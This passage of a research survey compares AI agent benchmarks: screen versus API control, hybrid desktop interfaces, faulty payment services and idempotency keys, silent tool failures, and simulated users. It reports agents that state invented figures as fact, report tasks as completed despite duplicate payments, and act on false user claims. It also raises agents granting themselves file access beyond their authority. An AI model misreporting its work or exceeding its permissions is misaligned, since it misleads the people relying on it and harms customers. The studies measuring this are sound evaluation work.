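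Gu and colleagues also assembled 45 types of task that suit commands, such as deleting every installation file in a folder or finding the month's three largest categories of spending. Command-line agents completed 61% to 69% of these, and screen agents 22% to 33%. Because the team chose tasks that suit commands, these rates are weak evidence about everyday phone use. The results on tasks that combine information from several apps are more informative. No screen agent completed more than 11% of them, while command-line agents completed 26% to 48%. A phone screen usually shows one app at a time, whereas commands can fetch data from two apps and compare it directly.

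Ignoring part of the instructions was the most common problem in failed AndroidWorld runs for both interfaces, occurring in 87% of failed command-line runs and 73% of failed screen runs. Screen agents also tended to repeat the same step or quit early, while command-line agents tended to act against their own reasoning or check their work poorly.

Typing errors also lowered GPT-5.3 Codex's success rate on AndroidWorld. The rate rose by 12 to 14 points when the researchers added four structured tools for searching, reading and writing files and for querying databases, partly because the tools handled quotation marks correctly. Other models' rates changed by at most 1.4 points.

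*PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 120 PowerPoint tasks, such as sorting a table or changing a slide's background. The model fully completed 62% of the tasks when it edited the files through code, with the help of Anthropic's PowerPoint skill, and 45% when it clicked through PowerPoint in a browser. Human participants completed 80%.

The API agent lost its lead on the 30 hardest tasks, completing 30% compared with the screen agent's 35%, a difference of one or two tasks. It still earned more partial credit (0.61 compared with 0.48), so it typically got further. The API agent struggled with features that programming tools for PowerPoint cover poorly, including SmartArt diagrams, design themes and links between slides. The screen agent was limited to 30 steps per task and averaged about 26 on the hardest ones, so the limit may have kept it from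 completing some of them.

### The same operations on a screen and through an API

*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) compares on-screen controls with an API when both offer the same operations. Aggarwal and Welleck built four programs in which an agent moves through a three-dimensional scene, finds its way with help from a guide, marks parts of objects in a 3D scan, or marks moving objects in a video. The same model used both interfaces in each program.

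On a scale from 0 to 100, the screen agent scored higher than the API agent at moving through a scene (85.2 to 83.9) and on the 3D scans (28.1 to 26.7), while the API agent scored higher at finding the way with a guide (67.4 to 63.4) and on the videos (95.8 to 94.6). The largest gap was four points.

This is good evidence that a modern agent does nearly as well by clicking as by calling an API when both can do the same things. It is weaker evidence about ordinary office software, because the researchers designed these screens for the tasks, and a program like PowerPoint has far more menus and hidden settings. They also report one score per interface without a margin of error, so there may be a real difference of a few points.

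### Why the comparisons disagree

Operation coverage, meaning how much of the work the available commands can do, best explains the pattern of results. Zhou and colleagues barred their agents from editing files directly. The remaining commands could reach 37.6% of checkpoints, and agents using the screen did better. Gu and colleagues let their agents read and change the phone's files and databases, and found command sequences that solved 89% of the AndroidWorld tasks. Command-line agents did better in that study. When Aggarwal and Welleck made coverage equal, neither interface had a clear advantage. These studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive, but Zhou and colleagues' repair experiment, which changed only the commands, also supports this explanation.

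A benchmark with more of one kind of task will also favour the interface that suits that task, even if the researchers match everything else. Commands suit jobs that apply one rule to many items, combine data from several apps, or produce a structured file such as a diagram. Screens suit jobs where the program already guides a person through the steps, as on many web pages.

Newer models may also have narrowed the gap between screen agents and API agents. According to Aggarwal and Welleck, screen agents trailed far behind two years ago because they could not click precisely, but the gap has been closing. They cite two works, without giving figures for either. They say their own *Programming with Pixels* (2026), on software engineering, shows the gap narrowing with successive generations of Claude. They also say the strongest agents in *ApprenticeBench* (2026), from the company NeoCognition,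 do at least as well through screens as through APIs. *Programming with Pixels* compares agents that use only the screen with agents that have some help from an API, so it doesn't measure how well an API works alone.

Models have improved at using commands as well as screens. GPT-5.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4 with the same commands. The gap between interfaces measured with 2025 models is therefore a poor guide to the gap today, and the interface that did better then may now do worse. None of these comparisons includes the strongest current models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

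### Giving an agent both

An agent that has both a screen and an API can fall back on one when the other fails. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten desktop applications. The agent completed 53.2% of the tasks with MCP tools alone, 70.7% with the screen and 75.1% with both. The screen agent could also run shell commands, so the 70.7% does not reflect screen use alone.

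The tools' main weakness was again missing operations, which caused 48% of failures when the agent had only MCP tools. When the agent used the screen, imprecise clicks caused 5% of failures and the five-minute time limit caused 19%. The researchers attribute most of the rest to the model's reasoning.

The agent completed nine more tasks with both interfaces than with the screen alone, though chance could explain much of this small difference. Seven of the nine came from the 45 hardest tasks, where the success rate rose from 35.6% to 51.1%. On the easiest tasks, which take a person up to five steps on the screen, the agent completed 90.4% either way. A second interface seems to help most when a task takes many steps on the screen, because one call can replace a series of clicks.

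Newer systems add another way of reading the screen. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface, released by Microsoft Research in October 2026, that gives an agent three channels to the same desktop: code and typed commands, the ordinary screen, and accessibility data. Accessibility data is a list of a program's controls with their names, values and states, which programs publish for screen readers and other assistive software. An agent can use it to press the "OK" button by referring to the button itself, without working out where it is in a picture.

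The agent decides which channel to use at each step. In one run in the image editor GIMP, GPT-5.4 typed a value through the accessibility channel, but the value did not appear in the updated list of controls. The agent took a screenshot, saw that the value had been entered, and went back to the accessibility channel to press "OK".

### Guarding against outdated views

An agent that uses several channels, such as a screen and a command line, has more ways to act on outdated information, because an action in one channel can change what the agent saw through another. For example, if the agent takes a screenshot of Audacity's tracks and then runs a command that opens a warning window on top of them, a click based on that screenshot would hit the warning.

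Hybrid Computer Use runs a check immediately before each desktop action. When the agent refers to a control in the accessibility data, the software looks up the live control and confirms that it is the same one and can perform the action. If the control has disappeared or been replaced, the software rejects the action and never substitutes a control with a similar name.

When the agent clicks at a position on the screen, the software compares the current windows with those in the last screenshot. It checks the desktop's size, which windows are visible, how they overlap, which one is active, and what lies at the target point. If anything has changed, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. If the agent sent several actions at once, a failed check also stops the remaining ones.

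The click on the warning window would fail this check. But if the command adds a new track at the top of the list, the other tracks move down while the windows stay the same, so a check that compares windows would probably let the click through to the wrong track.

Checks on windows and controls also would not show that a command has changed a file on disk while the program still has the old version open. If the agent then saves from the screen, it may overwrite the command's changes. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a set of 16 desktop applications for training agents by adding small adapters that refresh a program's window after a command has edited its project.

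The researchers left Microsoft's guards on in every test of individual components, so it is unclear how many failures the guards prevent. In 1,083 runs with the full interface, 88 of 10,783 calls to the desktop tools (0.8%) returned an error about something out of date. Without a guard, some of those calls might have changed the wrong thing and returned no error.

### Results with one channel removed

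Wang and colleagues at Microsoft removed parts of the interface one at a time and ran GPT-5.4 three times on 361 tasks from the original OSWorld. They also tested CUA Driver, an open-source interface that offers the same three channels but requires more separate calls to check results. The score is the average share of each task completed, and a step is one response from the model.

| Setup | Score (%) | Steps per task |
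|---|---|---|
| Full interface | 65.6 | 28.6 |
| Without the screen | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Without accessibility data | 62.8 | 33.3 |
| Without written guidance | 64.0 | 33.5 |
| CUA Driver | 62.3 | 40.7 |

Removing accessibility data lowered the score by 2.8 points, and the loss was at least 2.4 points in each of the three runs. Removing the screen made no measurable difference to the score, though the agent needed 12% more steps. The researchers never removed code and typed commands, so the experiment does not show which channel matters most. It also does not show that agents can generally do without a screen, because some programs draw their own controls and publish no accessibility data for them. In those programs, an agent may have no way other than the screen to see what it is doing.

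The written guidance explains when to use each channel and how to recover from errors. With it, the share of the agent's desktop calls that had badly formed arguments fell from 17.4% to 1.4%, but the score changed by only 1.6 points because the agent could usually correct a rejected call and try again.

The full interface also beat CUA Driver with three other models, by 2.9 to 12.9 points. The largest gain, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, came mostly from tasks on which CUA Driver reached the 100-step limit. With the much stronger GPT-6 Astra on the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the share of tasks fully completed rose only from 31.5% to 32.4%, a difference of one task. The partial score rose from 68.8% to 72.4%, and the agent made 30% fewer tool calls. For a model this strong, a better interface seems to reduce work more than it reduces failures.

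How well an agent uses several channels depends partly on its training. Shi and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 4,923 successful runs that mixed screen actions with commands. On 160 new tasks that call for both, the trained model succeeded roughly three times as often as it had before training and used 60% fewer tokens.

Models also differ in which channel they use most. When they used the desktop tools in Microsoft's interface, GPT-5.4 made 80% of its calls through accessibility data, while Claude Opus 5.5 made 94% through the screen. Removing the screen did not lower GPT-5.4's score, but it would probably lower Claude Opus 5.5's.

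## External services that keep state, fail or change

Most of the tests described so far ran on software used only for the test. It answered every call, changed only when the agent or the test script changed it, and was reset before the next run. External services, such as the shop's payment provider, can fail or change independently of the test. The provider may answer too late (a timeout), refuse calls because the agent has made too many in a minute (a rate limit), or reject an expired login. A new refund may take two minutes to appear in its search results, and a colleague may cancel the order while the agent is still reading it. The provider may also change its interface. If it renames the "amount" field, the agent's next call fails with an error. If it switches the amount from euros to cents, a call meant to refund €36 succeeds but refunds only 36 cents. Resetting the test also can't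 undo payments or emails that the agent has already sent.

The strongest current models usually recover when they can look up what happened to a failed request. They still pay twice when a delayed request goes through after they have checked on it. Weaker models often treat incomplete data as complete.

### A refund whose reply gets lost

Suppose the agent calls "create refund" for 36 euros. The provider pays the customer, but its reply never reaches the harness, which reports a timeout after 30 seconds. The agent assumes the refund failed and sends it again, so the customer receives 72 euros.

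If the request had never reached the provider, the agent would have seen the same timeout, and sending the refund again would have been correct. An agent that always resends after a timeout pays twice whenever the first request went through. In *UndoBench* (2026), this happened in all 400 runs of five workflows that had no protection against repeats. An agent that never resends avoids this but leaves customers unpaid when the first request was lost.

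A more careful agent checks whether the refund exists and resends the request only if it doesn't. This works if the provider's records are current and the first request is no longer in progress. If the first request is still waiting in a queue, the agent finds no refund and sends a second request, and both go through.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. The proof compares a case in which the first request is lost with one in which it takes effect after a long delay. Until the delay ends, the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty list in both cases. Any agent that reliably finishes the job in the first case must resend at some point, so it will also resend in the second if the delay is long enough. Checking is sufficient only if the provider guarantees a maximum delay and the agent waits that long before checking.

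Even rare timeouts add up over a long job. If each write has a 2% chance of an ambiguous reply, a job with 20 writes has a 33% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰). If the payment went through in half of those cases, an agent that always resends will make at least one double payment in about 18% of such jobs. The formula assumes that timeouts are independent, but real outages tend to come in bursts, so more jobs would have no timeouts and some would have several.

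### Making a repeated request harmless

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but paying 36 euros is not. Whether a repeated message does harm depends on the system that receives it. In the simulated payment systems of *FinalityBench* (2026), the processor keeps one status per operation, so a second "settled" message changes nothing. The ledger adds a new entry for every message, so the same repeat doubles the recorded amount.

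An idempotency key is a unique label that makes a payment request safe to repeat. The agent or harness sends the key with the request, and the provider stores it with the result. Suppose the first refund request, with the key "4417-jacket-1", times out and the agent sends it again with the same key. If the provider has already paid, it recognises the key and returns the original result without paying again. If the first request is still in a queue, the provider processes whichever copy it reaches first and ignores the other.

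The key has to stay the same for every attempt at one refund and differ between separate refunds. If the customer later returns the second jacket, that refund needs a new key, or the provider will treat it as a repeat. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window. A harness that uses this method should store the key, because recomputing it in the next time window would produce a different one. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) cites a study called Rubicon, which found that agents used new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries after a crash and proposes leaving the keys to the software that runs the agent.

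### How often agents repeat an action

Li tested nine models on jobs such as billing customers and announcing a software release, using six simulated services. Each faulty run contained one fault, and a hidden record showed every action the services had carried out. Li instructed the agent to do everything exactly once.

When a reply was lost, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. But when the first request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the strong models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs, with GPT-6 Astra at 25% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 68%. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still caused a duplicate. Most were waiting for the service's records to update, but they timed the wait from the error rather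 than from when the request would take effect, which they didn't know.

Agents caused duplicates in 13% of runs when they could not look up the result, compared with about 30% when they could. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator, who always knew the answer in this test.

Li then tested four models with the same faults, but changed the services so that every action that was unsafe to repeat accepted an idempotency key. Originally, only the billing service and one social network accepted these keys. The table shows the percentage of runs with a duplicate. The first row is higher than the 0.5% above because the four models include a weak one.

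| Fault | Keys on few actions | Keys on all unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after the action | 9 | 4 |
| Server error reported after the action | 21 | 6 |
| Request still in progress | 61 | 9 |
| Batch half completed | 25 | 0 |
| Network delivers the request twice | 74 | 7 |

The agents attached keys in 98% of runs without extra instruction. When they reused the original key after a delayed request, they never caused a duplicate. Nearly all the remaining duplicates after a delayed request came from runs in which the first attempt had no key. These results are strong evidence that the shop should prefer a payment provider that accepts keys, and that its harness should attach them. The last row is the clearest case, because the agent sees no error and has no reason to check.

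The harness can also cause duplicates, because many programs automatically resend failed requests. When Li added automatic retries, the share of faulty runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness had repeated the action before the model saw an error. The shop should turn off automatic retries for any payment call that has no key.

The agent may not tell the shop about these errors. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. Removing the explicit instruction to act once raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup could resolve, mostly because of the weaker models.

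*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) measured how much one such fault lowers the success rate. The study ran 16 models on about 600 tasks in simulated everyday apps, with and without a single server error on a write the task required. The error didn't show whether the write had gone through. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | No fault | One ambiguous error |
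|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6 | 96.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4 | 76.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.6 | 38.3 |
| Average of all 16 | 69.5 | 56.6 |

The fault did not measurably lower the success rates of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but it lowered those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 13 and 16 points, although both had scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra without it. A model's success rate on a working service therefore does not reliably predict how it handles an ambiguous error. The test did not include delayed requests, which often led to duplicates even with strong models in Li's experiment.

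These pass rates also miss some double payments. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to send 200 dollars to each of eight coworkers, and the first payment went through but returned an error. In one run, the agent checked its payments and moved on to the next coworker. In another, it paid the first coworker again, which emptied the account, and it charged the last payment to the user's card. Both runs passed because the test checked the recipients and the size of each payment, but not the number of payments.

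### Reported errors and silent ones

An expired login or a rate limit produces an error message that the agent can read. But a service can also return wrong, incomplete or outdated data in the normal format. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) simulates such bugs. For example, a service might ignore the last filter in a search, so a request for unpaid orders from March returns unpaid orders from every month, with the usual success code.

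Agents notice silent errors much less often than explicit ones. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 24 multi-step tasks with one fault injected per run. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs when the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

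Noticing a fault matters less if the agent can finish its task without fixing it. Kraishan compared the final state of each run with that of a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout, a renamed argument or a wrong value matched 59% to 60% of the time, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. But the comparison covers only what the agent changed, not what it told the user, so a run could still match if the agent gave the user a wrong balance it had read.

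*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) checked the answers themselves. It tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, in a total of 2,100 runs with faults. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in each way for four of the faults.

| Fault | Correct answer | Admitted failure or no answer | Wrong answer stated as fact |
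|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 60.0 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 53.4 | 13.2 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 78.1 | 15.3 |
| Incomplete data | 39.5 | 22.2 | 38.3 |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. To test whether the incomplete data caused such false answers, the researchers replaced it with a refusal at the same point in the task. False answers fell from 35.2% to 16.0%.

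A better model reduces this problem but does not remove it. DeepSeek-V4 gave false answers in only 5.5% of all faulty runs, but in 27.2% of those with incomplete data. An instruction to report missing data and never invent values helped when the service reported an error, but did nothing for incomplete data, because the agent had no sign that anything was missing. A second model that checked the answers also missed most of these cases, because a sum over half the rows matches the rows the agent received. If the provider states how many refunds a search matched, the shop's harness can compare that number with the number of rows it received. This would catch a shortened list, but not a service that got both the count and the list wrong in the same way.

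Persistent faults reduce success rates the most. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, made roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls fail for the older model Gemini 2.0 Flash, and success fell by about 7.5% with a simple agent design. Many of these faults went away on a retry, and the agent recovered from 38 of 47. Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, injected mostly permanent faults into the MCP tools of two open models, gpt-oss 20B and 120B. The average completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no larger share of its score than the smaller one. The two experiments also differ in models and scoring, but it makes sense that persistent faults do more damage, because if a payment provider is down all day, the agent can at best report the outage.

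### Services that change between tasks

An agent that works for the shop for months will keep notes on how the shop's systems work, and some of them will go out of date. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tests how agents cope with this, using a benchmark of 352 tasks in 18 simulated environments, including cinema booking, purchasing and medical appointments. It covers 20 models. The agent does 16 to 32 tasks in a row in each environment and can save notes for later ones. The environment changes without notice one to three times. For example, purchase approvals move to a different tool, or old user accounts lose their authority.

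One of the 18 environments directly tests the lost-reply problem. The agent has to recover failed requests to an outside provider so that each takes effect exactly once. The rules for recovering from timeouts, rate limits, provider errors and queued requests change at the ninth of 16 tasks. The benchmark's main scores pool all 18 environments, so they don't show how often agents caused duplicates in this one.

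Across all environments, the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 81.1 out of 100 with its notes but 50.4 on the first task after a change. GPT-6 Astra averaged 77.5 and 42.1, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 75.0 and 46.8. Harder tasks don't seem to explain the drop, because Huang and colleagues also ran every task without saved notes, and the advantage from notes shrank by 36 to 40 points when resources, structures or tools changed.

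The agents corrected their notes slowly. When a model's notes had been right before the change, they contained 21% of the new information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. The notes also kept about 90% of the information that was still valid. The benchmark limits how much an agent can look up so that notes are worth keeping, and no model scored above 26 without them. An agent that can check the current rules before every task should lose less when the rules change.

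Unreliable tools can also affect how well a model learns. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected random tool failures in a study of training small models to plan trips, and concluded that training needs a stable environment. This finding does not show how often a trained agent fails when a live service breaks.

### When a test service is too easy or broken

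Most benchmarks replace live services with mocks, programs that imitate them, and reset everything between runs. This makes results repeatable and avoids affecting real customers, but it removes many of the problems described above. A mock that always answers immediately never causes an ambiguous timeout, and a login won't expire during a five-minute test. Resetting also removes late writes from earlier runs, which Casheekar and Tangirala found could change the result of the next run.

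Scoring can hide failures even when the test includes a fault. According to *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, the Rubicon study found that the scoring program of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, accepts a duplicated refund. Injected faults can also have no effect. The incomplete-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs in which Kaynar and colleagues triggered it, for example because the tool had returned only one row. They included those runs in their results, so incomplete data probably has a larger effect than they measured.

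A broken mock can have the opposite effect and fail an agent that did everything right. Some mocks report that a write succeeded but store nothing. A careful agent that looks up a refund it issued will find none and may then issue it again or report a failure, while an agent that never checks will pass. A mock that ignores idempotency keys would record two payments when an agent correctly retries with the same key.

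How often this happens is unclear, but an experiment by Kaynar and colleagues shows how much a restricted test can lower a score. Their agents worked with real files, and in the main experiment the researchers stopped them from repairing a file's permissions. DeepSeek-V4 completed 9.7% of the tasks in which it met a "permission denied" error, compared with 81.9% when the researchers allowed the repair. A mock that only returns a fixed error message has no permissions to repair, so the agent would fail in most of those runs. Whether the repair should count as a success depends on the agent's authority. The shop might be glad if the agent unlocked its own report, but not if it gave itself access to the payroll.

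Developers can find some broken mocks by running a scripted agent that always takes the correct steps. If the script fails, the test is at fault. Li ran such a script before testing any models and confirmed that resending with the same key never causes a duplicate.

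## Working with a user, and testing with a simulated one

An agent depends on its user but cannot control them, just as with an outside service. Users leave out details, change their minds, and sometimes make changes to their own orders or devices while the agent is working. Agents are much more likely to fail when they have to get information from a user. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, found that GPT-5.5 failed 22% of tasks when it had all the information from the start and 58% when it had to ask the user for some of it.

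Nearly all such figures come from tests with a simulated user, whose habits and mistakes affect the result. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) changed only the simulated user, and one agent's average success rate shifted by 15 percentage points. Most simulated users are also easier to deal with than real people, so published failure rates are often too low.

### One refund request over several messages

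When a customer with two recent orders asks for a refund without saying which one, the agent has to ask a question the customer can answer. Someone who has lost the order email probably can't give an order number, but most people can choose between "the jacket from Monday" and "the boots from Thursday".

The customer picks the jacket. The agent finds that the return period ended yesterday and the shop now offers only exchanges, so it has to explain this and get a new decision. The customer asks for a larger size, as long as it costs no more. The larger size costs five euros more, so the agent has to ask again before placing the order.

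These exchanges would have been unnecessary if the first message had contained everything, and each one gives the agent a chance to fail. The agent may choose an order without asking, or remember the new size and forget the price limit. The customer may also cancel the order on the shop's website during the conversation.

### Guiding a user who holds some of the tools

In technical support, the customer has to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends τ-bench with 114 phone-support tasks. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the simulated user can operate the phone. The agent has 13 tools, such as one that looks up a customer, and the user has 30, such as one that switches off airplane mode. A program builds each task by combining several faults, and another checks at the end whether the service works.

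To measure how working through a user affects performance, the researchers also had the agent work alone, with all the tools and a ticket describing the problem. Working with the user raised GPT-4.1's failure rate by 18 points, from about 48% to 66%, and o4-mini's by 25 points, from about 33% to 58%.

The comparison is not strictly matched, because the ticket also included the criteria for success. The simulated user's mistakes may also explain a few points of the difference, since they made the task impossible in 3 of 50 conversations that the researchers inspected. In a third setup, the agent still had to work through the user but received the full list of correct steps. Both models did better with the list, so part of their difficulty was working out what to do.

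Agents succeeded less often when they had to guide a user than when they worked alone. The gap was 30 to 40 points on tasks that needed few actions. It was under 20 points on the longest tasks, because agents failed most of those even when they worked alone.

The kind of user seemed to matter too. Agents tended to do better with a simulated 41-year-old office administrator used to phones than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered. But each task had only one type of user, so differences in task difficulty may explain the result. Users with no description were at least as hard to help as the librarian. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), the difference between expert and non-expert users shrank when a stronger model played them, perhaps because a strong model is too competent to play a confused customer convincingly.

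### Newer models on the phone tasks

No published experiment appears to have used newer models to repeat the comparison between working alone and guiding a user. However, these models' scores with a user limit how much they could gain by working alone. In *XYEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 87.7% of the phone-support tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 93.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 97.4%, so Gemini could gain at most 2.6 points. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists several models at about 99%.

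Guiding a cooperative user through a known procedure is therefore no longer a major cause of failure for the best models. The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar procedures, because the tasks have been public since 2025 and newer models may have trained on similar ones.

The same models can do much worse when they receive bad advice. *XYEval* ran the tasks again with misleading suggestions. On airline tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 90% to 52%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 86% to 64%. Both lost about 10 points on retail tasks. On phone-support tasks, GPT-5.5 lost 11 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost none. An agent that copes well with a sensible customer may still fail often with one who confidently proposes the wrong solution.

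### Asking for information that only the user has

AppWorld-UL tests whether agents notice that they need to ask the user something. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues changed tasks that an agent could complete alone in nine simulated everyday apps so that it had to consult the user. Some requests are ambiguous, such as "return the shirt I bought last week" when the user bought several. Others are impossible as stated, such as forwarding an email to an address that doesn't exist. In a third group, the user wants to approve a step under certain conditions, such as when the price of a purchase has gone up. Of the 516 tasks, 210 combine two or three of these types.

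The simulated user has a short list of questions and answers, and gives an answer only if the agent's question matches one on the list. To pass, the agent must ask every necessary question and reach the correct final state. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate, at 48.6%.

The researchers then varied how GPT-5.5 got the user's information.

| Condition | Tasks completed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
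| Original tasks, no user needed | 85.3% |
| User's information given at the start | 78.1% |
| Agent has to ask | 41.8% |
| User refuses to answer | 12.8% |

The 41.8% figure counts a run as successful only if the agent also asked the necessary questions, while the other figures depend on the final state alone. This should make little difference, because agents had asked all the necessary questions in the runs that reached the correct final state.

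This is the best available evidence on how much a user raises a current model's failure rate, because the second and third rows use the same model and the same tasks. But every task in the benchmark requires the agent to ask a question, while most customers of a real shop may give enough detail without being asked. If one request in ten were unclear and the effect were the same size, the shop's overall failure rate would rise by about 3.6 points.

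In failed runs, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, and more than half of the questions they asked were unnecessary. Some agents asked more questions than others and still scored lower, so telling an agent to ask more often may only annoy customers.

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues describe five common errors, without counting them. In the shop, they would look like this:

- The agent refunds the first order it finds and never notices the second.
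- It notices both orders but invents a reason to pick the newer one.
- It asks the customer how to proceed without mentioning that there are two orders.
- It gets a clear answer and then forgets an earlier condition, such as the price limit.
- It asks two questions in one message and applies the reply to the wrong one.

Claude Opus 4.7 completed 50% to 62% of the tasks with one kind of problem and 35.7% of those with two or three. If it had an independent 57% chance of handling each problem, it would complete about a third of the tasks with two. The combined tasks therefore seem about as hard as one would expect from the difficulty of each problem alone.

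Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, found similar errors in a simulated bank, where agents must look up the rules in about 700 documents. They used a language model to explain the failures and traced about 23% of them to inefficient searches and unjustified assumptions. In one task, a user asks which account has the best referral bonus, and many agents assume the user means credit cards.

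In about 4% of failures, the agent believed the user too readily. For example, a user claims that the bank has approved all of their disputes, and the agent pays out the credits even though its own system has just listed a dispute as under review. In another 5%, the agent did things in the wrong order. For example, a user asks to dispute a charge and then to raise a credit limit, but the bank rejects any increase while a dispute is open, so an agent that follows the user's order fails the second request.

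### Mistakes by the simulated user

A simulated user can make mistakes, such as inventing an order number, abandoning its goal or ending the conversation too early. The test then records a failure that the agent could not have prevented.

Barres, Dong and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations between a GPT-4.1 agent and a user simulated by GPT-4.1. They counted an error as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

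| Tasks | Conversations | Any user error | Critical user error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Phone support | 50 | 16% | 6% |

GPT-4.1 failed 44% of the airline tasks. If the simulated user made 13% of the conversations impossible to complete, it could have caused up to 30% of those failures, and even a perfect agent could have scored only 87%. Several newer models score about 90% on airline tasks, so the simulated users in those tests must make fewer critical errors.

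The phone-support user is more reliable because it has less to make up. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the user checks a simulated phone and reports the result. Shi, Zytek and colleagues also limit what their user can decide by writing rules for the important moments in each task. Under one rule, the user asks for express delivery if the agent asks about shipping. The researchers found critical user errors in 4 of 194 conversations (2%).

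The question-and-answer list in AppWorld-UL has a similar effect. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues checked 312 of the user's replies and found 4 wrong ones (1.3%). If errors were independent, about 4% of conversations with three replies would contain a wrong one. GPT-5.5's score varied little with three different models playing the user, ranging from 39.2% to 44.5%.

Simulated users still make many mistakes in some settings. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated τ-bench into Japanese and adapted its names, addresses and prices. The agent GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 retail runs. A language model attributed 36 of these failures to the simulated user, 23 to the agent and 4 to the scoring. The researchers suspect that their simulated user follows its instructions less closely in Japanese than in English.

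The better the agent, the more these errors distort its failure rate. The simulated user spoiled about 10% of the Japanese retail runs. That would be a modest share of the failures for an agent that failed half its tasks, but it is a much larger share for GLM-5.2, which failed only 18%.

Discarding every conversation in which the simulated user went wrong is only a partial solution. A poor agent can cause the user's mistakes, so this would also remove some of the weakest agents' worst runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the agents' success rates were closely correlated with the simulated user's (0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The paper attributes this to agents confusing the simulated user by ignoring its questions or repeating themselves.

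### One agent with seven simulated users

Jain and Sandhu measured how much the simulated user affects an agent's score. They ran GPT-5.5 as the agent on each of 375 tasks seven times, each time with a different model playing the user. The tasks came from the airline, retail and phone-support sets and from the banking tasks in τ-Knowledge.

They also scored the user separately from the agent. Each simulated user receives private instructions that describe its goal, the information it has and how it should behave. Claude Opus 4.8 turned these instructions into 2,141 yes-or-no criteria, about six per task, and a second model checked the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without being told which model had played the user. The last column of the table gives the percentage of conversations in which the user met every criterion, and the other columns give GPT-5.5's success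 rate, also as a percentage.

| Model playing the user | Airline | Retail | Phone support | Bank | Average | User met all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.0 | 88.6 | 96.5 | 45.4 | 79.6 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 45.8 | 78.4 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.0 | 86.0 | 89.5 | 44.3 | 77.9 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 31B | 84.0 | 76.3 | 91.2 | 43.3 | 73.7 | 84.5 |
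| Gemma 26B | 88.0 | 72.8 | 83.3 | 43.8 | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.0 | 71.9 | 94.7 | 41.2 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
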